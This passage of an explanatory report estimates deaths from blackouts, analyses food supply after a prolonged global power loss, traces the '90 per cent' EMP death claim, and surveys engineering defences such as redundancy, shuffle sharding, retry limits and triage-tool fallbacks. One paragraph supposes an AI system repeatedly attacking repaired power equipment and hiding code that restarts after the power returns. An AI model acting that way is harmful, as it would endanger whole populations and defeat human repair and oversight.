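The Iberian blackout is harder to interpret. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained three models on deaths in 22 Spanish and Portuguese regions from 2010 to 2024, chose the one that predicted best, and used it to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. They estimated 167 excess deaths over three days in Spain (95 per cent credible interval 28 to 300) and six in Portugal (−65 to 73). Officials had confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal.

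Spain's mortality monitoring system produced a similar but less certain estimate. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. Eleven of the 162 comparison days had a larger three-day excess, so ordinary variation could explain this one.

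The two studies also disagree about who died. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the clearest excess among women aged 85 and over, whereas García-García and colleagues found it among people aged 65 to 84. Neither study found a clear excess on the day of the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou could not tell whether people died later or registrars recorded some of that day's deaths late. Over the full week, their estimate of excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. The estimate may have fallen because some very frail people had died a few days early, or because the extra days added too much random variation.

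Even the relative size of the increase is unclear. Konstantinoudis and Riou put it at 2.4 per cent, but an excess of 167 deaths would be 4.8 per cent of the 3,483 that García-García and colleagues expected in Spain over the three days.

*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* studied nursing home residents, who depend on care, after Hurricane Irma in Florida. Mortality within seven days was about 25 per cent higher in homes that lost power than in homes that kept it. The comparison is useful because all the homes were in the path of the same hurricane, although those that lost power may also have had more storm damage. Outages do not always raise mortality this much. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect from an outage around Tokyo.

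### Three days across the whole world

About 173,000 people died on an average day in 2025, according to United Nations figures cited by Statistics Times (2025). At that rate, about 519,000 people die in three days. A billion deaths would be more than 1,900 times that number, and the 2.1 billion in the CyberSprawl story about 4,000 times.

The measured blackouts can be applied to the world in two ways. For New York and Spain, the calculation multiplies 519,000 by the percentage increase in deaths. For Texas, it uses the number of people who lost power, roughly 12 million over five days according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The 702 excess deaths amount to about one for every 17,000 of them. Applying that rate to 8.2 billion people gives the last figure in the table:

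| If the whole world had the same increase as | Extra deaths |
|---|---|
| Spain 2025 (4.8%) | 25,000 |
| New York 2003 (28%) | 145,000 |
| Texas 2021 (one per 17,000 people) | 480,000 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. New York's figures alone are so uncertain that the interval for non-accidental deaths, 12 to 41 per cent, means the worldwide total could be from about 60,000 to 210,000.

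The New York figure may be too low for a global event because that blackout ended before many batteries, fuel tanks and medicine supplies had run out. If deaths rose by 28 per cent on the first day, 56 per cent on the second and 112 per cent on the third, there would be about 340,000 extra deaths. New York could also get fuel, generators and ambulances from places that still had power, whereas in a worldwide outage every hospital would need the same help at once. Many poorer countries have fewer generators, and some places would almost certainly be dangerously hot or cold during the outage.

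Other differences would lower the death toll. The New York blackout came on a hot day, in a city of tall buildings where people depend on lifts. A farming village in mild weather would probably lose fewer people. It is unclear how far the differences cancel out, but the New York increase would have to be almost 7,000 times larger to produce a billion deaths.

### Whether cities would run out of drinking water

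Such comparisons could be misleading because the measured blackouts ended before most people ran out of drinking water. Suppose the pumps stop at once in a city of 20 million during a heat wave. Most adults can survive about three days without water in mild weather, but less in severe heat. If much of the city had nothing to drink, thousands or even millions could die before the power returned.

For that to happen, people would have to run out of stored water as well as tap water. A New York City Health Department survey found that 58 per cent of New Yorkers had a working torch and enough water and food for three days. Many of the others would have had some water. A family of four needs roughly 36 litres to drink over three days, and a household hot-water tank often holds more than 100. Shops also stock bottled drinks, and many people would fill baths and buckets while the taps still ran.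 People in flats without a tank would have less stored water.

Gravity keeps some water flowing, as it did in the Iberian blackout. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that in 2003, New York buildings with more than six floors lost the pumps that supply drinking water. Healthy residents can carry water up from a lower tap, but those who cannot manage the stairs need a neighbour's help. Gravity supplies less water in other places, such as Germany, where Petermann and colleagues expected it to deliver considerably less than the pumps and none to high ground.

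Germany also has 5,200 emergency wells, about one for every 16,000 people. To give each of those people three litres a day, a well would have to supply just over half a litre a second around the clock. That is a modest flow, but queues would be long and some districts would be far from a well. Rivers and lakes could supply more if people could make the water safe.

Texas was a partial test in 2021, when millions of people were without power and water for days (Community Impact, 2022). The official list attributes all 246 deaths to six causes, and thirst is not one of them. But the weather was cold and other states could send bottled water, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a heat wave in which every city needs help.

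If one in a thousand of the world's four billion city dwellers found nothing to drink for three days and died, the toll would be four million, far more than any of the blackout-based estimates. Desert cities that rely on desalinated seawater are especially vulnerable. For a billion people to die of thirst, one person in eight worldwide would have to find no water in a tank, shop, well or river, or at a neighbour's home.

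Unsafe water would usually kill more slowly. Petermann and colleagues warn that many sewage pumps have no backup power, so sewage can escape from the pipes. Many of the infections sewage causes take days to develop, so some victims would die after services had returned. Boiling or disinfecting water prevents most of these infections but requires fuel or chemicals.

Roughly 700 million people already live without electricity, and more than two billion do not use the internet. Others live in cities where supplies fail so often that households keep their own water tanks. A three-day outage could still harm all these people by closing a clinic or stopping a borehole pump, but far fewer of them than people with reliable services depend from hour to hour on a machine that needs power.

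## What would have to fail for billions to die

If a three-day event left electricity and networks down for months, hunger would become the main danger. The world usually has several months of food in store, so people would starve at first because food couldn't reach them, and only later because farmers had grown too little. A software failure might stop deliveries in many places at once, but to kill billions it would have to stop them almost everywhere for months.

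### From the shop to the next harvest

Shops would be in trouble within hours, because card payments and the systems that send each shop's sales data to warehouses need electricity and a network. Without generators, chilled and frozen food would spoil within days.

Cities hold little food. In the early 2000s, the US Congress set up a commission to study attacks by electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a wide area. The commission's chairman, William Graham, agreed at a 2008 hearing that the average city has about three days of food (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). Rationing could stretch that supply, but not for months.

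Farms would have problems just as quickly. *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021) notes that electricity pumps water for irrigation and livestock, and supplied about 20 per cent of the energy used in US crop production in 2012. Without water, animals can die within days, though crops take longer to fail.

Mills, dairies and slaughterhouses also need power. Dry grain would be the most useful food in a long blackout, because it keeps for months without refrigeration and people can boil it whole or grind it by hand. A shortage of fertiliser or pesticides takes longer to cause hunger, because it reduces the next harvest.

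| Time without power | What fails |
|---|---|
| Hours to days | Card payments, stock ordering, refrigeration, electric irrigation pumps, water for livestock |
| Days to weeks | City food stocks, milling and packing, generators that get no more fuel |
| Next harvest | Crops short of fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation |
| The harvest after that | Crops grown without tractor fuel or any remaining fertiliser and pesticides |

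### Crop yields without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far harvests would fall if a catastrophe cut off electricity worldwide. It covers wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into small cells and compared each cell's yield with its use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. Their model has the form

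ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is an input or a local condition and each b is its estimated effect. Because of the logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cuts a yield by 20 per cent and losing machinery cuts it by 25 per cent, losing both leaves 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 per cent.

In the first year of the scenario, powered irrigation pumps stop, but farmers still have fuel for their tractors. Factories no longer make fertiliser or pesticides, so farmers use what is left in storage, roughly a tenth of the normal amount. People slaughter most livestock for food, which also reduces the supply of manure. From the second year, there is no fuel, fertiliser or pesticide, and cattle pull the ploughs.

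| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Crop yields fall most in the most industrialised regions. In North America and Oceania, they fall by about 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent in the second. Some farming areas, including parts of central Europe, lose up to 75 per cent. Africa loses less, about 26 per cent on average, because many of its farmers use few of these inputs. African countries that import grain could still go hungry if exporters stopped selling it.

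Real losses would probably be larger than Moersdorf and colleagues estimated. Their model leaves out seed because they had no suitable worldwide data, but most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year. It also estimates only the yield of existing fields, so it doesn't account for land that farmers would leave unplanted without tractors. For rice, it implausibly predicts that yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, which suggests that its estimate of rice losses is too low. An earlier study, based on pre-industrial yields, estimated an overall loss of 60 per cent.

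### Whether there would be enough food

Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world has four to seven months of food in reserve. Wheat, the worst-affected crop, would still produce 63 per cent of its normal harvest in the first year. Adding four months of reserves, a third of a year's supply, brings the total to 96 per cent of a normal year's supply. On these figures, a famine in the first year would result mainly from failed distribution.

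The second year would be harder because people would have eaten the reserves. The world grows roughly 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals a year. A 48 per cent loss would leave about half a kilogram a day for each of 8.2 billion people, if none went to animals or fuel. That is around 1,700 calories, too little for most adults, but potatoes, beans and other crops would add to it.

Someone would still have to deliver the grain, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues. They count about 147 million tonnes of diesel in storage, while farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. They reserve the diesel for farm machinery and leave petrol for transport, although most lorries also run on diesel. Their study does not estimate deaths.

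Delivering a minimal ration would take little of that diesel. A city of a million people would need 500 tonnes of grain a day, which 20 large lorries could carry. On a 1,000-kilometre round trip, they would burn about 7,000 litres in total. Supplying all four billion city dwellers for a year would take about 9 million tonnes of diesel, well within the 36 million left after farming. Organising the deliveries would be harder, because drivers, fuel and grain would have to be in the same place on the same day without working telephones.

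Many proposed emergency foods, such as protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, would not help in a long blackout because factories have to make them. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could increase production of alternative foods without foreign trade, but it covers a disaster in which farming stops and infrastructure is undamaged, so its findings have little bearing on a blackout.

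The options that need no electricity are simpler. People could eat the corn and soybeans that now feed animals, and soybeans also take nitrogen from the air, which reduces the need for fertiliser. Early research suggests that people could extract nutrients from leaves. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest using the first year to build wagons and hand tools and to plan new crop rotations. They also recommend that countries agree in advance how to handle export bans, which can cause hunger even when there is enough food.

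Changing farming methods before a disaster is more contentious. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that methods needing fewer industrial inputs, such as organic farming, could make the food supply more resilient, but they acknowledge that organic farming may need more land. *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, in Advanced Science News, quotes the objections that organic agriculture "is not the solution" and that farm households respond to economic incentives.

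There are few independent estimates of the losses. *Catastrophic risks to food*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), also gives losses of up to 48 per cent for staple foods, but ALLFED employs several of the researchers who worked on the Moersdorf study.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its electricity grid. Some customers waited almost a year for power to return. The island is therefore a measured example of a long loss of services, although the storm also killed people in other ways.

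The first official count of deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, this was far too low, partly because Puerto Rico had not adopted the US procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. A study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government attributed 2,975 deaths to the hurricane. A later review of the competing estimates, which accounted for the many people who had left the island, concluded that there may have been 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths by early spring 2018.

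*Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* notes that total excess deaths from Maria were up to 70 times the official counts, which implies a top estimate of around 4,500. The estimates differ partly because researchers chose different periods and statistical methods. They also had to decide how many people were still on the island, since a smaller population would normally have fewer deaths.

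Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so the 2,975 deaths attributed to Hurricane Maria amount to about one in 1,100. The same rate worldwide would mean about 7 million deaths, or about 11 million using the highest estimate of Maria's death toll. Both figures include deaths from wind and flooding, which a software failure would not cause.

Ships and aircraft also brought food, fuel and generators to Puerto Rico, and crews from the mainland helped rebuild the power lines. The death toll would probably have been much higher without that help, but the worldwide death rate would have to be about a hundred times the island's to kill a billion people.

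### Where the 90 per cent claim came from

A much higher figure often appears in American debates about the grid. Pry (2014), who had worked for the EMP commission, told a House subcommittee that a solar storm or a nuclear EMP attack could kill "9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and societal collapse. Newspapers repeated the claim, and Physics Today's *conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic pulse catastrophe* quotes an opinion article that did so.

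The figure began as a comparison with the nineteenth century. *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), written by Graham, Pry and former CIA director James Woolsey and published in The National Interest, reproduces the early exchanges. At a House hearing in July 2004, Representative Roscoe Bartlett suggested that an EMP attack would send the country back a century and reduce its population by two-thirds. Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, replied that the population had been almost ten times smaller in the late nineteenth century, and that the country no longer had the horses and mules that once pulled its farm machinery.

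The 90 per cent figure seems to date from March 2005. The article quotes Wood telling a Senate subcommittee that an EMP attack "might cause the deaths of 90 percent" of the American people. It also quotes him giving the commission's estimate of deaths from a blackout of more than a year, which was tens of millions and "perhaps a great deal more". Tens of millions could be as little as a tenth of the population.

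At the 2008 House hearing, Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication, in which 90 per cent of Americans die within a year of an EMP attack. He asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." Graham said that the country had no experience of such a loss, and that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

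Woolsey later told another Senate committee that there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90 per cent. According to POWER Magazine, he attributed them to the EMP Commission's 2008 report, *Critical National Infrastructures*. But in the recorded exchanges, Wood and Graham supported the figures with past population sizes and cited no calculation of how many people would starve.

The result of the comparison depends on the year chosen. The National Interest article puts the US population at 50 million in 1882, 110 million in 1922 and 330 million in 2019. If the country could support only its 1882 population, 85 per cent of people would die, compared with 67 per cent if it could support its 1922 population. A past population also does not show how many people the land could have fed. The United States exported grain in the 1880s, so its farms were growing more than its people ate.

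Most Americans now have none of the draft animals, hand tools or farming experience that Americans had in the nineteenth century, which makes the danger greater. But modern Americans have stores of fuel, and machines that work for as long as the fuel lasts. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that North America would lose 48 per cent of its yield from the second year. That estimate does not support 90 per cent deaths unless distribution also fails or farmers leave much of the land unplanted.

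The claim also assumes severe physical damage, which other officials doubted for telephones. At the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2005 hearing, *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security*, Peter Fonash of the Department of Homeland Security cited two decades of studies and tests and testified that an EMP attack would seriously disrupt telecommunications, but that they would be "rapidly restored". He was describing the equipment of the time, and working telephone exchanges would still need electricity.

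Graham, Pry and Wood were trying to persuade Congress to pay for protection, so they had a reason to stress the worst case. They may still be right that a year without electricity would kill tens of millions of Americans. But the analogy they offered for the 90 per cent figure is too weak to support such a precise number.

### Whether software could do it without destroying equipment

For billions to die, a failure would have to be nearly global and either cause lasting damage or make a restart impossible. Manual operation would also have to be inadequate, food distribution would have to fail, and no effective aid could arrive. An EMP attack or a solar storm could cause lasting damage by burning out large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to manufacture. A software or AI failure would have to meet these conditions in other ways.

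A single software defect could disable many computers at once if they all run the same software, as in the CrowdStrike failure. But power grids use varied equipment and many are not connected to one another, so one defect is unlikely to stop most of them. A coordinated attack could exploit several defects at once. Moersdorf and colleagues list such an attack as a possible cause of global infrastructure loss, but note that attacks on power systems have so far been limited in scope.

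Lasting damage is much harder to cause with software alone. Engineers can reinstall a program or bypass the computer that runs it, but they have to replace a melted transformer. Graham said in 2008 that the blackout of August 2003 had damaged nothing in the power system because its protective equipment worked, and power returned within two days. A software fault that disabled this equipment could let electrical faults burn out transformers, but the lasting damage would then be physical.

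An AI system that kept attacking repaired equipment would be more dangerous than a single failure. But it would need computers, electricity and usually a network, so if it caused a worldwide blackout, data centres could keep it running only until their generators ran out of fuel. Malicious code could still survive in switched-off equipment and start again when the power returned, so engineers would have to find it or restart the equipment without its usual software.

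Repair crews can often operate equipment by hand, as they did in Italy in 2003. They could still do this after a software failure if enough people knew how. An extreme pandemic, which Moersdorf and colleagues list as another possible cause of global infrastructure loss, could leave too few of those people without damaging any equipment. A pandemic and a software failure together would therefore be much worse than either alone.

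Of the things that would have to fail for billions to die, food distribution is the one a software failure could most easily stop for a few days. The failure could halt payments, orders and deliveries while warehouses were still full. Keeping distribution stopped for months would be harder, because shops could use paper records and governments could give food away. Hoarding, unrest or export bans might prolong the shortage after the computers were working again.

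Aid depends largely on the size of the affected area. Graham argued in 2004 that the rest of the country could help a single bombed city, but that an EMP attack might cover too large an area for outsiders to bring in enough support. A near-global software failure would create the same problem. Nearby areas could still help each other if somebody could arrange transport, for example to move grain from a farming district to a city without it.

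These five conditions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the danger. Suppose each has a one in ten chance. If they were independent, the chance of all five occurring together would be one in 100,000. But if each condition after the first has an even chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the chance is one in 160. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

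Wood told the Senate subcommittee in 2005 that failed systems can delay one another's repair. He thought severe enough outages could eventually leave the country unable to support a large part of its population. The argument also applies to software failures, but repair crews can break this feedback loop, as they did within a day in Italy and Spain.

### Why even this might not be permanent

Civilisation could survive a catastrophe that killed billions. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, in which no humans remain, from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. They argue that widespread failure is not enough to show that either would happen. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why all of them would die.

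Sienicki and Sienicki express part of this distinction as a formula:

P(permanent outcome after a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once the catastrophe has happened. If the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance and Q is 90 per cent, the chance that it happens and leads to a permanent outcome is one in 10,000. Sienicki and Sienicki also count the permanent loss of human influence over the future as such an outcome, and it could happen without the catastrophe.

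Q depends on what survives as well as on how many people die. Two disasters with the same death toll could lead to very different futures if seed, engineers and technical manuals survived only one of them.

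## Redundancy, isolation and graceful degradation

Engineers cannot prevent every fault in a large system, so many of their defences limit how far a fault spreads. Each defence suits a particular kind of fault, costs money or reduces performance, and can itself cause a failure.

### Spare capacity and shared causes

Redundancy protects against the failure of a single part. Suppose a service has two power supplies, either of which can carry the whole load, and each is out of order 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a common cause, such as a faulty batch of components, the figure becomes

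0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

The service now has no power for about nine and a half hours a year. A third supply exposed to the same cause would shorten that by only about 40 minutes, while halving the share of failures that have a common cause would shorten it by more than four hours. Replacing one unit with a different make may therefore be better than adding a third. But staff then have to maintain two kinds of equipment, which may not work well together. This may have been a problem with the FAA's old and new routers.

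Cloud companies apply redundancy to whole sites. An AWS region has several availability zones, which do not share power and are far enough apart that one tornado is unlikely to hit them all. A service in three zones survives the loss of one only if the other two can carry everything, so each must normally run below 67 per cent of its capacity. Amazon uses 66 per cent of the load it has tested, according to Amazon Builders' Library's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, an article for engineers. The amount of spare capacity falls as the number of zones rises:

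| Zones | Highest safe load in each | Spare capacity as a share of normal load |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 20% |

Spare capacity is expensive, especially for an AI company that already limits its customers' usage. A cheaper plan is to start new machines when a zone fails. Amazon's engineers advise against relying on this because starting machines requires the control plane, which is more complex than the servers it directs and more likely to malfunction in an emergency. In October 2025, for example, AWS customers had trouble starting new machines for hours. AWS's *Static stability* recommends the recovery methods that require the fewest changes.

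Failover also depends on detecting the fault. A stopped server is easy to detect, but one that passes its health checks while mishandling real requests is not. If one zone in three has such a fault, and a request passes through five services, each in a randomly chosen zone, the request has a (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent, chance of avoiding the faulty zone. If each service calls the next one in its own zone, the chance is 67 per cent, however many services there are. Amazon therefore keeps some basic network traffic inside a single zone, although this gives the company and its customers more equipment to configure.

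Zones in the same region can still fail together. SC Media's *Cloud resilience model invalidated by systemic threats* (2026) warns that a grid failure, natural disaster or war could affect a whole region and also disable the tools customers need to move their work elsewhere. A copy in a distant region avoids this, but laws on where data must stay prevent some banks and hospitals from using one.

### Cells and shuffled pairs

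Spare servers can also help a fault spread. Suppose a customer sends a request that crashes any server that processes it. If the load balancer passes the request to another server, that one crashes too, and so on until none are left. Isolation prevents this by keeping the request away from most of the servers.

Engineers often isolate failures by dividing a service into cells. Each cell is a small copy of the service, and a fixed rule, such as one based on account numbers, assigns each customer to a cell. If one of twenty equal cells fails, 5 per cent of customers lose service. Each cell needs its own spare capacity, because sharing servers between cells would weaken the isolation.

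AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) describes two ways to lose the benefit of dividing a system into cells. If every request needs a complicated directory to find its cell, a fault in the directory can stop all requests. Cells that call one another can also spread their faults. Microsoft's partitions failed in a similar way in November 2026, when traffic from failing partitions reached healthy servers.

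Shuffle sharding reduces the damage further by giving customers different combinations of servers. Amazon Builders' Library's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with eight servers, two for each customer. With four fixed pairs, a harmful customer disables one pair, and a quarter of all customers lose service. If a customer can have any two of the eight, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs, and only customers with the same pair as the harmful one, about 1 in 28, lose both servers.

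Another 12 of the 28 pairs include one of the harmful customer's servers, so 43 per cent of customers lose one of their two servers. Shuffling affects more customers than fixed pairs do, but most of them only slightly. Their programs have to try the second server when the first does not respond, and the second server needs spare capacity for the extra work. If all customers are the same size and divide their requests equally, each of the six surviving servers receives about 29 per cent more work, so it must normally run below 78 per cent of capacity. With fixed pairs, the surviving servers receive no extra work.

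Amazon developed shuffle sharding for its DNS service, Route 53, because attackers often flood DNS servers with false requests. Equipment to filter every customer's traffic would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Route 53 instead assigns each internet domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and no two customers' domains share more than two servers. Amazon reports that an attack on one domain does not affect the others, but its article gives no measurements.

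Shuffling does not help when every server has the same defect or gives out the same wrong information. In October 2025 the address record for Amazon's DynamoDB database was empty, so trying another name server would not have helped.

### Keeping an overload from sustaining itself

Retries help when a fault is brief, but they can sustain a larger failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for self-sustaining overloads, found 21, and added one from Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the published cases, and engineers had to shed load in more than 55 per cent. The longest failure lasted over three days.

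At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were of this kind. The study cannot show how common such overloads are, because companies seldom publish reports on small outages and some reports lacked detail. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes them as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

Brooker (2021) quotes earlier research by Bronson and colleagues, who regard the feedback loop as the root cause because many different triggers can start the same loop. If an engineer fixes only the trigger, a different one may therefore cause the same outage again.

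Engineers can weaken the loop by limiting retries. Retries at several layers multiply, so *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, generally recommends retrying at only one layer. It also describes a limit called a token bucket, in which each retry uses one token and tokens refill at a fixed rate. Suppose a program makes 100 requests a second and retries each failed request up to three times. If every attempt fails, it sends 400 requests a second. With a bucket that refills at five tokens a second, it sends only 105 once the initial tokens run out. However, some requests will fail that would have succeeded with one more attempt.

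Programs can also wait before they retry. With exponential backoff, the wait grows after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four. But programs that fail at the same moment and wait the same time will retry together. Adding randomness to the wait, which engineers call jitter, spreads the retries out. If 10,000 programs each wait exactly ten seconds, the server receives 10,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time between zero and twenty seconds, the average wait is still ten seconds, but the server receives about 500 requests a second.

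In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. A client program repeated each unanswered request every four steps. The system recovered from a small surge, but after a more severe one the backlog kept growing even when demand had returned to 30, because the server spent much of its time on repeats of requests it had already answered.

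Exponential backoff eliminated the failure in this model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer a separate queue that puts original requests ahead of retries, because it avoids the delays that backoff adds. The server can then handle five more requests per step than it receives, so it can work through the backlog. The model is much simpler than a real service, but it suggests that processing requests in a better order can sometimes save those that load shedding would refuse.

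Slow requests can overload a service even if nobody retries them. In an example from Google, a service has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second, each lasting a tenth of a second, so only 100 threads are usually busy. Then part of a database fails, and 5 per cent of requests never finish. If the service waits 100 seconds before abandoning each one, those requests alone need 5,000 threads, and about 80 per cent of all requests fail. With a one-second limit, they would need only 50 threads, and the other 95 per cent of requests would succeed.

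When too many calls to another service fail, a software circuit breaker blocks further calls for a while and returns an error immediately. This frees the waiting threads and reduces the load on the failing service. The breaker then lets a few calls through to check whether the service has recovered.

A badly set breaker can make a small fault worse. In Google's example, a breaker that opened at 5 per cent errors would also block the 95 per cent of requests that the database could still answer. Amazon's engineers say breakers are hard to test and can significantly delay recovery. They limit retries with token buckets to reduce this risk.

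### Refusing requests and switching off features

If demand still exceeds capacity, the operator has to refuse some requests, which is called load shedding. Google's engineers recommend that servers refuse requests early, before doing much work on them. They also recommend short queues for services with steady traffic, and sometimes answering the newest request first, because someone whose search has waited ten seconds has probably reloaded the page. Load shedding works less well if refusing a request takes nearly as much work as answering it, or if the client immediately tries again.

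Graceful degradation lets a service answer more people with the same servers by doing less work for each. When Google Search is overloaded, it searches a smaller part of its index, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*.

Meta has published detailed measurements of this method. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets staff switch off less important features of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. For example, Facebook can show comments in chronological order instead of using a model to rank them. The features fall into three levels, which aim to save 5, 10 and 20 per cent of a product's computing demand.

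On 27 October 2022, demand for Facebook rose unexpectedly around the daily peak. Staff switched off one level of features at about 6.35 a.m. and another at 7.15, and restored them at around 8.00 without an outage. In one test of the strictest level of cuts, people spent 11 per cent less time in the app, and comments, posts and similar activity fell by 5 per cent. Meta considered these losses much better than an outage. It also found that buying enough servers for every surge would be too expensive.

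The main drawback is the engineering work, since some Meta products have hundreds of switches. Delays can also be a problem. Staff can change features on Meta's servers within seconds, but one method of changing them on users' phones takes about 30 minutes. Some services also have fewer features they can switch off. A social network can do without ranked comments for an hour, but an email service cannot stop delivering mail for long.

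A fallback that does more work than the normal method is dangerous. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* (2022) warns against letting users' programs bypass a cache, a store of ready answers, when something fails. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache in front of it handles nine requests in ten, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If every request bypasses the cache, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

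Fallbacks can also fail because nobody has used them recently. Google's engineers recommend regularly running a few servers near overload so that the degraded mode gets used. Meta tests its switches on small groups of users and, once a quarter, briefly on everyone.

### Updates, rollback and deliberate faults

Staged updates limit the damage from a defect in new software. For its EC2 service, Amazon installs a new version on one machine, then on a fraction of the machines, and it updates each zone in a region on a different day. If the new version fails, engineers can restore the old one in that zone while the other zones carry the load. This requires the same spare capacity that protects against a power cut.

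A defect like Microsoft's, which appears only under unusual conditions, can still get through. Suppose those conditions occur on one day in a hundred. A week at the first stage then has about a 7 per cent chance of revealing the defect, and ten weeks have about an even chance. Waiting that long would be reckless if the update also closed a security hole that attackers were using.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Google's engineers advise checking recent changes during a cascading failure and considering whether to reverse them. This is easier if the service keeps a record of every change. But the old version has to work with everything that has changed since. If the new version has stored data in a format the old one cannot read, for example, rolling back may cause a second failure.

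Servers can keep running without the control plane if each has its own copy of the settings it needs. For example, a physical server in EC2 stores the information it needs to direct network traffic. If the control plane fails, the server continues to exchange traffic but may not learn about new machines or security rules. This is usually better than stopping, although a new rule meant to block an attacker might have no effect.

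Deliberately causing faults can reveal problems that are hard to predict from a design. Google's engineers recommend increasing the load on a component until it breaks, then reducing the load to see whether the component recovers without help. They also suggest tests on a small part of the live service, such as suddenly removing a cluster's capacity or making a less important backend stop responding. An unresponsive backend is a harder test than one that returns errors, because requests to it can occupy threads until they time out.

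Tests on a live service can disrupt real users, so the service needs spare capacity in case its defences fail. Laboratory tests are safer but may miss conditions that occur only in practice. Neither kind can cover combinations of failures that nobody has thought to try.

### Fallbacks for a hospital triage tool

AI services can use the same methods, but their fallbacks may continue to answer while giving worse answers. Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that helps nurses sort patients arriving at the emergency department. It reads the nurse's notes and the patient's records, then suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The nurse makes the decision. If the main model is unavailable, the tool moves down this list:

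| Source of the suggestion | What it needs | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Power, a network and the first provider | Nothing |
| Another provider's model | Power, a network and the second provider | Instructions tuned to the main model, and consistency between patients seen before and after the switch |
| Small model on a hospital computer | Power, which a generator can supply | Reliable reading of long records, rare illnesses and less common languages |
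| Written rules on a card | A nurse | Any automatic use of notes and records, and finer distinctions between patients |

A second provider helps most if it does not share a data centre or cloud company with the first. Based on the downtime Notebookcheck calculated for Claude and ChatGPT, a hospital that could use both would expect them to be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days if their outages were independent. If a tenth of ChatGPT's downtime came from causes that also stopped Claude, the figure would be about 50 minutes. The second provider may also run short of capacity if many other customers switch to it at once. It protects less against wrong answers than against outages, because strong models often make the same mistakes.

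The small local model can work without the internet, but the hospital should give it a narrower job. It might use only the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs, and refer doubtful cases to a senior nurse. The written rules are simpler still, and might send anyone who is struggling to breathe straight to a doctor. They cannot take account of a patient's history, so the hospital has to set them cautiously. This puts more patients in the urgent queue, and some of them wait longer. A patient whose danger shows only in old records may still get too low a priority unless a nurse notices the danger.

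The tool needs a rule for when to switch models. If it waits five seconds for each provider and both are down, every patient's suggestion takes at least ten seconds. A circuit breaker avoids this by sending later requests straight to the local model. The screen should show which method is in use so that nurses know how much to rely on it. When the main model is available again, hospitals should switch back at random times to avoid overloading it. Nurses should then reassess patients who are still waiting.

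A wrong answer is harder to detect than an outage. Xing and Lin propose checkpoints at which a very uncertain answer goes to a person or triggers a fallback. These checkpoints do not catch wrong answers given with high confidence. The hospital could partly protect against such errors by programming the written rules into the tool and using them to set a minimum urgency rating for every patient, which no model could lower. Staff would also be more likely to notice when the rules were out of date.

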